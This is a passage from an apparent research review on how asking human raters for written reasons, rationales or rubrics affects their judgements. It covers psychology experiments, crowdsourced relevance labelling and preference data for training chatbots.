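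Wilson and colleagues then looked for a standard that didn't depend on experts. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". The experimenters randomly chose 22 of the women to write why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman could pick one to take home. The posters were rolled up with the blank side showing, so the experimenter couldn't see which one she took.

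About 25 days later, another experimenter phoned and asked whether the woman still had the poster, whether she had hung it up, whether she planned to keep it, how much she liked it and what she would sell it for. The researchers combined the answers into a standardised score, on which zero is about average.

| Group | Average rating of art posters (1–9) | Average rating of humorous posters (1–9) | Took an art poster | Later satisfaction |
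|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 7.05 | 3.88 | 20 of 21 (95%) | 0.26 |
| Reasons | 6.05 | 5.46 | 14 of 22 (64%) | −0.26 |

If writing reasons made no difference, the two groups' choices would differ this much only about 2% of the time.

The reasons fit Wilson's explanation. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. Yet women who wrote no reasons strongly preferred the art posters, so the written reasons probably didn't reflect what usually drives people's reactions to the posters. A research assistant judged how much liking each woman's reasons expressed, and these judgments correlated 0.93 with the women's later ratings. That correlation alone can't show that the reasons changed the ratings, because people also say nicer things about posters they already like. The difference between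 the two randomly chosen groups is stronger evidence that giving reasons changed the ratings.

The women who wrote reasons rated their chosen posters slightly higher beforehand than the other group did, and they were still less satisfied later when the researchers adjusted for those ratings. Their highest and lowest ratings were about as far apart as the other group's, so they had not become indifferent. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the reasons faded once the posters were at home, and the women went back to looking at pictures in their usual way.

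Women who wrote reasons and still took an art poster were less satisfied later (−0.10) than those who took one without writing reasons (0.23). This doesn't fit the account above so well, because only women whose choice had changed should have regretted their choice. The least satisfied were those who wrote reasons and took a humorous poster (−0.45), but there were only six of them. These comparisons are risky because the women chose the posters themselves, though writing reasons may also have reduced satisfaction in some other way, perhaps by leaving people with complaints they remembered.

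Wilson explains the regret by assuming that people have a usual way of judging pictures, which giving reasons disturbs only for a while. Someone who thinks people construct preferences when asked could reply that the women constructed one preference in the laboratory and another at home. Either way, the preference that mattered was the one they had while living with the poster. People who use chatbots rarely write down why they like a reply, so labels given without reasons may be closer to their experience. This argument doesn't apply to faults that users don't notice, such as a wrong dose in medical advice.

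Women who had taken fewer art courses changed more. Their average rating of the humorous posters was 3.63 without reasons and 6.08 with them, compared with 4.17 and 4.97 among women who had taken more courses. The researchers had information on courses for only 35 women, and the difference in how much the two groups changed could be due to chance. But an earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn similarly found that analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of people who knew more. This may be because knowledgeable people's beliefs mostly agree with each other, so whichever ones come to mind support the view they already hold.

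### Attempts to repeat the effect

The jam study seems to have no published direct replication. Researchers have tested the idea behind it in other ways, with mixed results.

Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999), in *Thinking too much or too little?*, repeated the course experiment with some changes. Students who reflected on how they made their decision processed less of the information and were generally worse at telling important facts from unimportant ones. They also said they hadn't weighted the information as they should have, which makes it harder to argue that reflection had given them better priorities.

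Thorsteinson and Withrow describe a study by Halberstadt and Levine (1999) in which people who thought about their reasons were worse at predicting the winners of college basketball games than people who relied on intuition. The study could check predictions against the final scores, so it didn't need expert opinion as a standard, but predicting a winner differs from having a preference.

In Thorsteinson and Withrow's own experiment, listing reasons didn't significantly change students' ratings of apartments. They gave 153 students 15 facts about each of four apartments, showing each fact for four seconds. The best apartment had nine good points, three bad ones and three neutral ones, and the worst had three good, nine bad and three neutral. Some students then spent four minutes listing their reasons for liking and disliking the apartments. Others rated the apartments immediately, thought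 about them without writing, or did a distracting memory task. With about 38 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It was also a weak test of Wilson's explanation, because the students knew the apartments only from lists of facts and could put most of what they knew into words.

The best replication evidence concerns a related effect, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. In *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014), dozens of laboratories repeated the original experiment. People who described a robber from a video shortly before seeing a line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to pick the right person. When they wrote the description straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the drop was only about 4 points. Putting things into words can therefore interfere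 with a judgement, and the size of the effect depends heavily on timing.

Why this happens is less clear. *When words hurt* covers three explanations: the particular words may interfere, verbalising may change how people process what they see, or it may make them more cautious about choosing anyone. The first two are close to Wilson's account of preferences. Under the third, a rater who wrote reasons might more often call two answers about the same, even if no feature had gained weight.

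Newell and Shanks complain that the jam study has become folklore, as proof that too much thinking is bad. Wilson and Schooler had concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Other researchers later claimed that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking and let the unconscious work. In one study of fictional cars, 60% of people chose the best car after a distraction, compared with 25% after deliberate thought. But in a much larger experiment, with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option however they made the decision. That result is evidence against the folklore but not against Wilson's explanation, which doesn't depend on the unconscious solving anything.

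Another problem with the car studies is that the experimenters often decided for themselves which car was best, sometimes giving cupholders as much weight as fuel economy. Later studies asked people how important each feature was to them and found that most had chosen the car that best fitted their own priorities, whether they had thought about the choice, been distracted or answered immediately. A developer who finds that raters choose the "wrong" answer after giving reasons should check whether it is also wrong by the raters' own priorities.

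### When reasons help and when they hurt

The effect of giving reasons seems to depend on the task. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) reports that reasoning explicitly made people less accurate on an intuitive task and more accurate on an analytic one. Guessing which of two jokes will get the bigger laugh is roughly an intuitive task. Working out how much paint a room needs is analytic, because writing down the steps can expose a mistake.

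Asking people to justify their answers can also reduce careless mistakes. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020) tested several ways of making people reflect, using questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? The answer is second, but many people say first. People who had to justify their answers did better, while making people wait before answering didn't clearly help.

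Judging a chatbot's answers often involves both kinds of task. A rater who must explain a choice between two replies to a grieving user might notice that one gives the wrong helpline number but undervalue the other's kinder tone. Asking for reasons could therefore improve labels on factual prompts and worsen them on personal ones. Averaging over a whole dataset could hide both effects.

Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do no harm when the reasons that come to mind agree with a person's first reaction, even if they are the wrong reasons. Someone who likes a painting for its composition but credits the colours will go on liking it. They also expect little harm with something like a can opener, because there are only a few plausible reasons for liking one, and these are probably the real ones. They add that a first reaction sometimes ought to change, as with racial prejudice. A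 rater's dislike of answers in a regional dialect might be another example.

In earlier experiments, people who focused on how they felt, without trying to explain it, didn't change their attitudes in the same way as people who gave reasons. A developer who wants raters to take their time over poems could ask them to notice their reactions to each one before choosing, without asking for an explanation.

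More time to think may not solve the problem, and forcing people to keep thinking may even do harm. In another of Wilson's studies, people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Thorsteinson and Withrow describe experiments by Payne, Samper and colleagues (2008) in which people chose between lotteries. Those who had to think for a fixed period did worse than those who could stop when they liked, possibly because the extra time drew their attention to less important details. A minimum length for written explanations could have a similar effect on a rater who has already given the one reason that matters.

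### A change of weights or just more noise

Wilson's explanation implies that giving reasons shifts people's preferences in a predictable direction, towards whatever is easy to put into words. Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, found a less predictable effect. They asked people how much they liked each of 64 cartoon faces, which covered every combination of six features with two versions each, such as a straight or crooked nose. Half the participants first thought about why they liked each face.

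With so many ratings from each person, the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered to them by fitting an equation:

liking = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

Each x records which version of a feature the face has, and each b is the weight the person gives that feature. If x is 0 for a crooked nose and 1 for a straight one, a weight of 2 means the person likes a face two points more, on average, when its nose is straight. People who thought about their reasons used more variable and less consistent weights. A second experiment, with 60 photographs from a college yearbook, supported this conclusion.

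A rater explaining a series of verdicts might mention accuracy in the first, tone in the second and length in the third, because a different feature happened to stand out each time. Each explanation would sound reasonable, but the rater would be applying a different standard to every pair.

Noise and a shift shared by raters could both lower a single rater's agreement with experts, but averaging many labels would remove much of the noise and none of the shared shift. The poster study suggests a shared shift, because ratings of all three humorous posters rose and ratings of both paintings fell. The face study suggests noise. The results may differ because the faces were built from six simple features and had little appeal that is hard to put into words, but nobody has shown this.

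The weight people give each criterion can also change when they aren't asked for reasons. In *Featural processing in face preferences*, Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine (2003) had people rate the same 32 cartoon faces six times without asking for reasons. With practice, people relied more on whichever feature already mattered most to them. Experienced raters may therefore come to rely more on a favourite criterion without being prompted, and asking for reasons might sometimes remind them of the others.

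### Reasons for an audience

In the jam and poster studies, participants' written reasons were thrown away. But a rater's reasons go to a developer, who may reject them or stop hiring the rater, so the rater has to find reasons that will also satisfy the developer.

In a 1989 study, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option supported by the best reasons, and that this favours compromises. Suppose a rater has to choose among three explanations of mortgages that are 100, 300 and 900 words long. The middle one is easy to justify because it is fuller than the short one and quicker to read than the long one. If a 30-word answer replaces the 900-word one, the 300-word answer becomes the longest, and the rater can no longer justify it as a compromise even though its text is the same.

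Simonson found that products tended to gain buyers when they became the middle option, and that this effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others. The attraction effect, in which a product becomes more popular when it appears beside a clearly worse one, also tended to be stronger among these people. A comparison of two answers has no middle option, so these effects are more of a risk in projects like InstructGPT, where raters ranked at least four answers together. When raters compare only two answers, the safest verdict to defend may be that one is slightly better.

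Accountability, in psychology, is the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People tend to move towards the audience's view if they know it, and to defend what they said if they have already committed themselves.

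Raters who have read detailed guidelines usually know a lot about what their audience thinks, so on this evidence a request for reasons may well make them conform to those views. If a developer asked for reasons only after the rater had submitted a verdict, the request would not influence the verdict on the first pair. From the second pair onwards, the rater would expect the question and could choose whichever answer was easier to explain.

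In their review, Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished accountability for a process from accountability for an outcome. A rater who has to explain how they weighed two answers is accountable for the process, while one whose pay depends on matching an answer key is accountable for the outcome, even if they never explain a choice. Lerner and Tetlock favoured process accountability because people who have to defend a method tend to consider the evidence more evenly, while people who have to defend a result have more reason to justify past decisions.

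Later evidence is less encouraging. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, tested process accountability by having participants explain their judgements on randomly chosen trials. The researchers thought this might hinder tasks where people did best by comparing a new case with similar cases they remembered, and might help tasks where people had to weigh and combine separate pieces of information. It changed neither accuracy nor strategy on either kind of task.

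Having to justify their choices did make people less confident on those trials. This could affect preference data, because a rater who has to explain a verdict might choose the same answer but mark it "slightly better" instead of "better".

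## Written rationales in data labelling

Labelling projects collect rationales in several ways, each of which could affect the verdict differently.

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers to someone whose flight was cancelled. One lists the passenger's rights but gets the refund deadline wrong, and the other is vaguer but kinder. A rater who has to mark evidence in the text can highlight the wrong deadline, but kindness is hard to highlight because it runs through the whole answer. A rater who writes free-form reasons before the verdict could mention kindness, but the deadline is easier to explain, and the jam and poster studies suggest that explaining it would give it more weight. A rater who explains the verdict afterwards has already chosen, though perhaps with the explanation in mind. A rater who reads someone else's rationale first starts with an argument for one answer.

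### What developers want from rationales

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues argued that asking raters for rationales would make them try harder. A rater paid by the label can click at random, but inventing a believable rationale for a random label probably takes as much work as judging honestly. Raters can easily recognise ordinary attention checks, such as a request for the third word on a page, so they can pass them and still ignore the real question.

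Rationales also help when a label looks wrong. In a pilot study by McDonnell and colleagues, raters agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official answer key. The key included no reasons, so the researchers never found out why it differed and had to switch to different data. Reasons can also help raters challenge a developer. The labelling company CrowdFlower encouraged its customers to explain the answers to their test questions, and raters who disagreed could appeal.

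Developers may also want to train a model on the rationales themselves, which was their original purpose in machine learning.

### Copying evidence from web pages

McDonnell and colleagues tested written rationales on search results. Raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read what a searcher wanted and judged whether a web page was relevant. In one version they gave only a verdict, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Both versions covered the same 700 pages, with five raters per page, each paid five cents per label. The researchers compared the verdicts with existing expert labels and ignored the copied sentences.

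| Measure | Verdict only | Verdict and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five raters combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between raters (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per label, experienced raters | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

On this task, which had a right answer, asking raters for an excerpt improved both reliability and validity. Much of the gain probably came from reducing random error, since the difference in accuracy fell from 15 points to 6 when five raters' labels were combined. Even so, three labels with excerpts were almost 90% accurate, which was better than five without excerpts.

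However, the published figures are hard to reconcile. A kappa of 0.61 means raters agreed at least 80% of the time. If each rater was right only 65% of the time, they must often have made the same mistakes, and combining their labels should have helped much less than it did. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, although every measure of quality improved.

It is also unclear why the requirement worked. The researchers suggest that raters already look for supporting text, which would explain why experienced raters, those with at least 20 labels, took hardly any longer to provide it. But when Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues reanalysed the surviving part of the data in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), they found that experienced raters were 63% accurate without excerpts and 78.5% accurate with them. It is odd that copying out the supporting text helped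 so much if these raters were already looking for it.

Different people may have done the two versions of the task. Raters on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and anyone who expected copying excerpts to take longer could have picked something else for the same pay. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have avoided, abandoned or rushed the task, and leave the question for future research. They found that experienced raters contributed a similar share of the labels in both versions, and that inexperienced raters also did better with excerpts, so experience is an unlikely explanation. The excerpt task could still have attracted more careful people.

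McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter labels. Dropping labels whose excerpts didn't resemble another rater's raised the accuracy of five raters' combined labels from 92% to 96%. But *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same filters made labels less accurate in a larger project with about 25,000 labels. The filters would be even riskier for preferences, because two people can like the same answer for different good reasons.

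### Evidence that raters can quote

For someone who wants to adopt a dog, a sentence about dogs that need homes makes a web page relevant. A rater who has to find that sentence is less likely to miss it. Raters who have to find factual errors in a chatbot's answer should also be less likely to miss them, so the gain on search results may well carry over to comparisons of chatbot answers. It is less likely to carry over to comparisons of poems, where often no single line makes one better.

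Even search raters had trouble supporting a "not relevant" verdict with an excerpt, because no single passage can show that a page is irrelevant. They pasted in a notice about Adobe Flash, some filler Latin or just "N/A". Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only when raters called a page relevant, but worried that raters would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. Raters torn between two chatbot answers have a similar incentive to pick the one that is easier to support.

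The form of the rationale can also matter. McDonnell and colleagues decided against asking for keywords because raters might then have judged any page containing the search term to be relevant.

Studies of free-text explanations have had less encouraging results, even on tasks with correct answers. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Drapeau and colleagues in which raters explained their answers, read an argument for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further. In 2017, Chang and colleagues found that asking for explanations did not, on its own, make image labels more accurate.

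### Explanations of preference labels

NVIDIA collected free-text explanations for real preference labels in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The task was much like the later one for HelpSteer3, except that raters had little guidance on how to write their explanations. The explanations averaged four sentences, or about 100 words, and 53% contained the word "because". About 85% gave the verdict in the first sentence, so most read like the defence of a choice already made, though this doesn't show when the rater decided.

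The researchers then counted explanations that contained words associated with each quality, to find which qualities mattered to raters. Separately, they asked a language model whether each explanation discussed that quality.

| Quality | Found by keywords | Found by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Length | 4.0% | 23.6% |
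| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Correctness ranks first by word count, but helpfulness ranks first by a wide margin in the language model's results. One reason is that the keyword list had 21 words for correctness and only six for helpfulness. Coherence and length also swap places. A developer would therefore reach different conclusions about what raters valued depending on which column they used.

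Neither method can show what influenced the raters. The language model found stylistic qualities, such as friendliness or humour, in only 5.9% of explanations. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that telling raters to focus on substance worked. But the instruction may have changed what raters wrote more than how they chose. The guidelines ranked correctness and following instructions above formatting and clarity, and raters had just scored both answers for helpfulness and correctness. A rater who liked an answer for its friendly tone could easily have called it "more helpful".

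The explanations revealed some problems that the labels alone would not have shown. The scale had no option for a tie, yet some raters wrote that the two answers were equally good. Requiring explanations didn't guarantee agreement. The weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels and reached 0.878 only after the researchers removed outlying labels, contested pairs and pairs that averaged to a tie. Because every rater had to write an explanation, the data can't show whether the labels would have been better or worse without one.

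### Training on rationales

When raters label a film review as negative, they can also mark the words that made it negative. These marks can help in training a model, which would otherwise have to infer from the label alone which words mattered. In a 2007 study, Zaidan and colleagues found that marking the words doubled the time raters needed.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested one way of using such marks in *ER-TEST*. An algorithm estimates how much each word influenced the model's label, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rater's marks become a list of ones (important) and zeros (unimportant), and training tries to reduce

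total loss = label loss + λ × mismatch

The label loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and λ sets how much the rater's marks count. The mismatch can be the average squared difference between the rater's marks (1 for a marked word, 0 for any other) and the model's scores. Suppose the review says "a truly dull film" and the rater marks only "dull". If the model scores the four words 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, it is relying mostly on "film" and the mismatch is 0.295. If the scores change to 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the mismatch falls to 0.018.

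The extra training made little difference on text like the training data but could help a lot on unfamiliar text, where marking words was also a better use of raters' time than adding more labels. The method assumes that the words people mark are the ones that should matter. That is reasonable for a word like "dull", but if a preference depended on tone, the model would learn to rely on whatever words the rater could point to.

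Free-text explanations were less useful in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write an explanation and then name the better answer, and another to name the better answer without explaining. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, the model that wrote explanations scored 88.1 and the one that didn't scored 90.0. A conventional reward model trained on the direction and strength of the preferences scored 92.7.

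The model that wrote explanations still did better on difficult chat comparisons, which were the most like its training data, scoring 82.2 against 80.0 for the model that didn't. It fell furthest behind on maths and coding, where it scored 84.9 against 90.9. The explanations may have taught the model something about everyday chat that didn't transfer to other subjects, though the gain on chat is small.

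The researchers had also moved each verdict to the end of its explanation, although raters usually put it first. The model therefore had to reach a verdict from reasons that raters may have written to justify one they had already chosen. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and that more structured explanations might have worked better.

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA still required written explanations but asked for shorter ones. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on this data in 2025 scored about 10 points higher than the best earlier ones on two tests. But NVIDIA also made the dataset more than four times as large as its predecessor and used specialist raters for science, code and languages other than English, so the improvement can't be credited to shorter explanations.

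### Recalling personal experience before labelling

Prompting raters to reflect can also change their verdicts by changing what they think about. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Activating the Annotator*, using posts about immigration, religion and gender. They wrote the posts to be ambiguous, so that people with different backgrounds might reasonably disagree about whether a post was harmful.

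In the study, 104 raters each labelled ten posts, for a total of 1,040 labels. Sixty first read about a contested situation, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and discussed it with an AI interviewer that asked about their own experiences. The system, called AXLE, then turned the conversation into a short first-person story, which raters could consult while labelling. The other 44 raters labelled the posts without the reading, interview or story.

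Raters who had recalled their experiences gave an average harm score of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. They called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5% for the others. They also disagreed more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.066 for them and 0.111 for the others, so neither group agreed much more than expected by chance.

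Munir and colleagues also measured how widely the scores for each post were spread, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of raters who chose option i. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same score, 1 bit if raters split evenly between two scores, and 2.32 bits if they split evenly among all five. It averaged 2.05 bits among raters who had recalled their experiences and 1.88 among the others. Entropy estimates tend to be too low in small groups, but the difference in group size probably accounts for only about 0.02 bits of the gap.

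The higher scores could mean that raters noticed harms they would otherwise have missed, or that they guessed the researchers wanted them to find the posts harmful. Munir and colleagues admit the second possibility but think the greater disagreement among raters counts against it. That argument is weak, because a hint that influences only some raters also increases disagreement. If ten raters all score a post 2 and a hint moves five of them to 4, the entropy of their scores rises from 0 to 1 bit.

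The study doesn't test the effect of writing rationales, because both groups had to write at least 50 words about every post. It suggests that what raters think about beforehand matters even when the rationale requirement stays the same. These raters agreed less after thinking about their different lives, whereas looking for evidence on a shared page increased agreement among search raters. The drop in agreement doesn't mean that the labels got worse, because there was no right answer for how harmful the posts were.

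### Reading someone else's reasons

One rater's rationale can help another check the verdict. In a third version of McDonnell and colleagues' search task, reviewers saw the first rater's verdict and excerpt, then either kept or changed the verdict. One rater and one reviewer together were 85% accurate, almost as accurate as five raters who gave only verdicts. With four reviewers, accuracy rose to 96%.

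The excerpts raters copied made some mistakes obvious. One rater called a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. A reviewer read the passage and corrected the rating.

Reviewers also agreed with each other more than any other group did, with a kappa of 0.85. But they had all seen the same verdict and excerpt, which may have made their answers more alike. That did no harm here because the first verdict was usually right and reviewers could check it against the page, but people judging preferences may have nothing to check a verdict against.

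Model-written arguments can also sway people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and one answer was the bedroom. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer (a bedroom is private) and one against it (people often share bedrooms). The arguments mostly pointed out possibilities that people could have thought of on their own.

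Palta and colleagues found that arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points on one set of questions and 0.76 on another. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points on the two sets. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt.

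The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, however, so differences between the two studies may explain some of these changes. A safer comparison is between people who read arguments for an answer and people who read arguments against it. Their average ratings differed by 1.05 points on the first set and 0.77 on the second, still a large effect on a five-point scale.

These were judgements of plausibility, and preferences between chatbot answers might be harder or easier to change. Still, a developer who shows raters a model's critique before they choose risks recording the model's opinion as the rater's. Raters could also ask a chatbot for help without telling anyone. NVIDIA banned language-model tools for HelpSteer3, and Munir and colleagues stopped raters from pasting text into their answers.

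### How to test the requirement on preference labels

None of these studies randomly varied whether people comparing chatbot answers had to give a rationale. To test this, researchers could randomly assign raters to four groups after they had accepted the job. One group would give only verdicts, another would mark evidence first, a third would write reasons first, and a fourth would submit a final verdict before explaining it. Everyone would judge the same pairs for the same hourly pay. Researchers would have to record who quit and how much they had done before quitting, because if a requirement drove away careless raters, it could seem to have made everyone more careful.

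Raters who write reasons probably spend longer on each pair. A fifth group could write about something unrelated after reading the answers, as the comparison group did in the jam study. If that group's verdicts changed as much as those of raters who wrote reasons first, extra time or effort would be a likelier explanation than the act of giving reasons.

The choice of pairs would matter as much as the groups, because the possible effects of a rationale predict different results.

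| Pair | If raters become more careful | If nameable features gain weight | If choices become noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer contains a planted error and the two are otherwise equal | More choose the correct answer | More choose the correct answer | Fewer choose the correct answer |
| One answer is slightly clearer and the other is more moving | No clear prediction | More choose the clearer answer | Choices move towards an even split |
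| One answer is both clearer and more moving | The same or more choose it | Little change | Fewer choose it |

An experiment with only planted errors couldn't distinguish the first two effects.

Suppose 60% of people choose the more moving answer when they give only a verdict, and 55% do when they write reasons first. To detect that difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 1,530 independent choices per group. But one person's choices tend to be similar. If each rater judged 20 pairs and the correlation between their choices was 0.05, each group would need 1.95 times as many choices, or about 150 raters.

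A change in choices on the second kind of pair wouldn't show which group had judged better. To find out, the researchers could recruit people who had asked the questions themselves, let them keep the answer they chose, and ask them some weeks later whether it had helped and whether they would choose it again.

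## Judging with a rubric

Raters who write rationales choose their own reasons, whereas raters who use a rubric are given criteria in advance and decide how well each answer meets them. Much of the research on the benefits and drawbacks of rubrics comes from education, where people have long disagreed about how to mark student work.

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking an essay. In analytic grading, the marker judges the essay separately on each criterion and combines the results by a rule. In holistic grading, the marker grades the essay as a whole and then mentions criteria to explain the grade. Holistic grading was the norm in many areas of higher education until the mid-1990s. Analytic grading then spread, and by 2009 some universities required it.

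Sadler argues that holistic grading and grading against fixed criteria would give many essays different grades even if markers made no mistakes, because fixed criteria often miss what is distinctive about a piece of work. He makes an exception for tasks where the criteria cover everything that matters. A technical solution, for example, may be good simply because it works, runs efficiently and handles difficult cases. Chatbots produce both kinds of work, such as sorting algorithms and condolence notes. Sadler also accepts that nobody can independently establish an essay's true grade, which makes it hard to prove that the holistic grade is better.

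### From criteria to a score

In a common procedure that Sadler calls "rate-weight-sum", someone chooses the criteria and gives each a weight. The rater scores the answer on each criterion, and a formula adds up the weighted scores:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a message telling a close friend that she can't come to his wedding. The rubric has three criteria, each scored from 1 to 5.

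| Answer | Completeness | Clarity | Warmth | Total, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Answer A wins whenever completeness counts more than one and a half times as much as warmth. That might be sensible for a message to an airline, but probably not for one to a close friend. The formula uses the same weights for both. Adding up scores also lets an answer's strengths make up for a serious flaw. A warm, clear message that gets the bride's name wrong might score 3 for completeness and 5 for everything else. Its total under the first set of weights would be 4.0, which beats answer B.

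Weights can't make up for something important that the rubric leaves out. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but doesn't mention an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and does the calculation. The first answer wins under a rubric written by people, which requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The second wins under a rubric written by a language model, which checks only the calculation. The human-written rubric isn't necessarily right, since some users would rather have a rough figure. But in both cases, whoever wrote the rubric had decided which kind of answer would win before any rater saw the answers.

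Scores on separate criteria may also not be independent, because of the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer influences every score. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, cite studies that found this effect in essay marking. A rater who loves answer B for its warmth may give it an extra point for clarity, so the clarity score partly measures warmth. This makes the individual scores less informative, but it can also let them reflect a quality that the rubric left out.

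Asking about one criterion at a time might reduce the halo effect. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models as raters in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. The models' scores usually matched people's scores better when the models judged each criterion in a separate request. The researchers didn't try it with human raters, who would have to return to the same answer for each criterion.

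Finally, a rubric can produce ties between answers that differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues describe two answers about drinking water that both satisfied every item on the rubric. The language model judging them chose a winner using a criterion that wasn't in the rubric. A human rater would also have to go beyond the rubric or report a tie.

A study by Huynh and colleagues gives some indication of how much all these losses change the result. They compared people's overall scores for three sets of student essays with other people's scores on separate criteria. To avoid choosing weights for the criteria, they ranked one essay above another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The correlations (Kendall's tau) between the two kinds of score were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.68. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 would mean that the two methods put 80% of pairs in the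 same order. Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with the format. For instance, one of the separate criteria covered conventions such as spelling, which markers were supposed to ignore under a rubric for the overall scores.

A second dataset in the same study gives a fairer comparison, because the same experts scored how well each answer followed the user's instructions overall and also answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. The correlation between the overall scores and the yes-or-no totals was only about 0.54. The totals weighted every question equally, so the experts may have seen the same faults both times but cared about some much more than others.

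### The case for rubrics

People who favour rubrics know that a list of criteria is incomplete, but think its advantages outweigh what it leaves out. One advantage is transparency. A student who gets a low mark can see which criteria brought it down, and a developer can see whether a chatbot lost points for accuracy or for tone. A single preference label doesn't contain this information.

Rubrics also make labels easier to audit. If two raters disagree about an answer's total score, the developer can find the criterion on which they differ and clarify its wording. If outsiders think a criterion is unfair, they can remove it and check whether the ranking changes. A good rubric takes experts a long time to write. But other raters, and the language models that some developers now use to score answers during training, can reuse it for new answers to the same question.

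The strongest argument for rubrics is probably that they can reduce bias. Zhang and colleagues worry that judges reward answers for being long, neatly formatted or confident, even when those answers don't do what the user asked. A rater who has to check whether an answer gives exactly three reasons is less likely to overlook that it gives two. Such checks matter most for biases that raters share, because averaging their ratings can't remove those biases.

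These advantages depend on raters using the criteria as written. A halo effect would leave the developer with a detailed record of reasons that didn't determine the scores. Agreement between raters wouldn't rule this out because, as Yang and colleagues point out, rubrics can raise agreement just by narrowing what raters pay attention to.

Some education researchers prefer to rank essays by comparative judgement, in which markers pick the better of two essays at a time. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they score one on its own. Yang and colleagues cite Pollitt (2012), among others, for the view that comparing essays is more reliable than scoring them on a rubric. But the resulting ranking doesn't show why one essay beat another, which is a serious drawback for a student who wants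 to improve.

### Lawyers judging legal work

Yang and colleagues compared rubrics and simple choices using 30 tasks from a private test set made by Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. In one task, the chatbot had to draft an email explaining what a client may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Most criteria added points for things a good answer should contain, and others deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

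The researchers built differences in quality into the answers so that they wouldn't have to rely on either method to define quality. They told the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for every task. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences were realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

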